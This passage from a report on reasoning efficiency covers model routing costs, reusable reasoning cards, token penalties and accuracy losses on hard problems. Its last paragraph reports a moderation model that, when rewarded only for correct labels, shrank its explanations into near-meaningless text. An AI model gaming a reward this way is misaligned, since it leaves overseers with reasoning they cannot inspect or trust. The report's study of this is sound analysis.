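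Caldarella and colleagues examined DualMind-VLM, a similar model for questions with images. It averaged 11.2 reasoning steps and got 66.3% right, while VL-Rethinker, a model trained to think more, averaged 23.4 steps and got 66.6% right. The two models also differ in other ways, so the choice of when to think may not explain all of the difference in steps.

Routing sends easy requests to a cheaper model. Suppose every request produces 2,000 output tokens, which cost 10 cents from GPT-6 Astra and 2 cents from GPT-6 Sol. Sending 70% of requests to Sol lowers the average output cost by 5.6 cents, to 4.4 cents. If Sol gets 5% of those requests wrong that Astra would have got right, routing adds 35 mistakes per 1,000 requests. It is then worthwhile only if a mistake costs less than $1.60 on average, before counting the cost of the router.

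The saving would disappear if Sol needed five times as many tokens, and smaller models can write much more than larger ones on hard problems. Changing models during a conversation can also waste cached input, because one model can't use another's KV cache. Rereading 50,000 tokens costs 5 cents at Astra's cached price, but reading them for the first time with Sol costs 10 cents. With 2,000 tokens of output, the next answer would cost 15 cents from Astra and 12 cents from Sol, a much smaller percentage saving than on the output alone.

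A company needs to test a router on its own requests and measure the failures the router causes. It can start with a simple rule, such as sending address changes to the cheaper model and contract disputes to the better one. Such a rule costs little to set up but fails when a request that looks routine contains something unusual.

### Reusing reasoning

A model often works out the same method again when it meets a similar problem. Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking with Reasoning Skills*, tried to avoid this by storing methods in advance. They ran a model on a large set of solved problems, then had a stronger model turn each attempt into a short card describing when to use a method, what to do, what to avoid and what to check. Cards from failed attempts also explain how to correct the mistake.

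When a new question arrives, the software finds the most relevant cards and adds them to the prompt, one for maths or five for programming. The model needs no retraining, so the method also works with closed models. Zhao and colleagues calculated costs from a fixed ratio of input to output prices and included the longer prompt:

| Model and task | Change in output tokens | Change in cost | Change in accuracy |
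|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Doubao Seed, maths | −59.1% | −53.8% | −0.2 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash, maths | −18.5% | −17.5% | +0.7 points |
| GPT-OSS 120B, maths | −22.4% | −16.9% | None |
| GPT-4o-mini, maths | −20.6% | −6.9% | +1.8 points |
| Doubao Seed, programming | −10.3% | −6.0% | +0.8 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash, programming | −15.5% | −14.8% | −0.3 points |
| GPT-OSS 120B, programming | +1.9% | +4.8% | +4.1 points |
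| GPT-4o-mini, programming | −33.9% | −6.3% | +2.4 points |

The cost of adding the cards to the prompt offset most of GPT-4o-mini's saving on programming. Its answers were a third shorter, but they had averaged only 726 tokens, so there was little output to cut. When output costs five times as much as input, the cards recover their cost only if they remove at least one output token for every five tokens they add to the prompt. Caching is unlikely to help much, because different questions need different cards.

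For GPT-OSS 120B on programming, the cards raised the cost per problem by 4.8%. But accuracy rose from 54.2% to 58.3%, so the cost per correct answer fell by about 3%.

The costs in the table leave out the work of building the library. For maths, Zhao and colleagues used 93,000 source problems. If Doubao Seed needed as many tokens for each of these as for a test problem, solving them would take about 320 million tokens. At a saving of 2,042 tokens per question, the library would have to be used on more than 157,000 new questions to recover those tokens, not counting the tokens used to write the cards.

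A smaller library can lower accuracy. On 500 maths questions, GPT-OSS got 90.6% right without cards, 87.4% with a library of 30,000 cards and 91.2% with all 93,000. The method also worked less reliably on problems from outside the collection that supplied the cards. With a separate library of 7,616 cards and 120 contest questions, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy rose by 0.9 points, but its output grew by 8.6% and its cost by 9.0%. Costs fell in 20 of the 25 combinations of model and contest, and accuracy rose in 13. Zhao and colleagues didn't measure energy use, which would have to include processing the longer prompts and searching for cards.

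### Stopping too early on hard problems

A method that saves tokens on easy questions can lose accuracy on hard ones with little change in the average. Suppose nine in ten questions are easy, and the method halves the tokens spent on them without affecting accuracy. If accuracy on the remaining questions falls from 50% to 35%, overall accuracy falls by only 1.5 points. Yet the method now gets 30% fewer hard questions right, and those may be the ones where a buyer most needs the model's help.

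Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, tried to protect useful reasoning by penalising only some tokens. They compared the probability the model gave each token with the average for that response, and treated stretches of high-probability text as essential. When a response exceeded its budget, training discouraged the other tokens, but only if the answer was correct.

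Two uses of the word "Wait" in one trace illustrate the idea. One, near the beginning, had a higher-than-average probability and introduced a check that found a real misunderstanding. The other, more than 1,200 tokens later, had a much lower probability. It reopened a step that the model had already confirmed and led to about 700 more tokens. The method could still penalise a useful idea to which the model assigned a low probability, and such ideas may matter more on hard problems.

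In one version of the method, Qwen-8B's average output across four maths tests fell from 6,252 tokens to 1,476, a 76% cut, and its accuracy rose from 61.9% to 62.7%. Smaller models did less well. In another version, Qwen-0.6B's accuracy on AIME fell from 16.7% to 6.7%, or from five problems solved to two.

The result for Qwen-8B also depends on a tight limit. Zeng and colleagues stopped all responses from these models at 8,192 tokens. Before the new training, Qwen-8B averaged 7,737 tokens on AIME 2025, so the limit probably cut off many of its answers. It got 33.3% right, and the trained versions got 30.0% and 33.3%. Huang and colleagues allowed Qwen3-8B, apparently the same model, up to 32,768 tokens, and it averaged 18,342 tokens and got 67.3% right. The trained versions therefore did about as well as the original model under the 8,192-token limit, but solved only about half as many problems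 as it did under the higher limit.

Zhao and colleagues found a similar risk in prompts that demand brevity. On problems where GPT-OSS normally generated more than 10,000 tokens, asking it to keep to a token budget or write very short drafts reduced its accuracy. Their stored skills raised accuracy from about 45% to 80%. Some of that gain may come from how they chose the problems, since some runs are long because of bad luck and a second attempt would often go better. The brevity prompts also had a second attempt and still reduced accuracy, which makes the evidence against them more convincing.

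Evaluations of a stopping method should therefore report results on hard problems separately, with a token limit high enough for the original model to finish. The method should also allow the model to continue, for example at a higher effort setting when a program fails its tests. This would cost more on those problems but could keep most of the saving on the rest.

Very short reasoning can be a problem even when the final answer is right. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes training that rewarded a model only for choosing the correct label. The model's explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and some became almost meaningless text followed by "True" or "False". Shorter reasoning also leaves less for people to inspect, which matters when a moderator has to explain why a post was removed.
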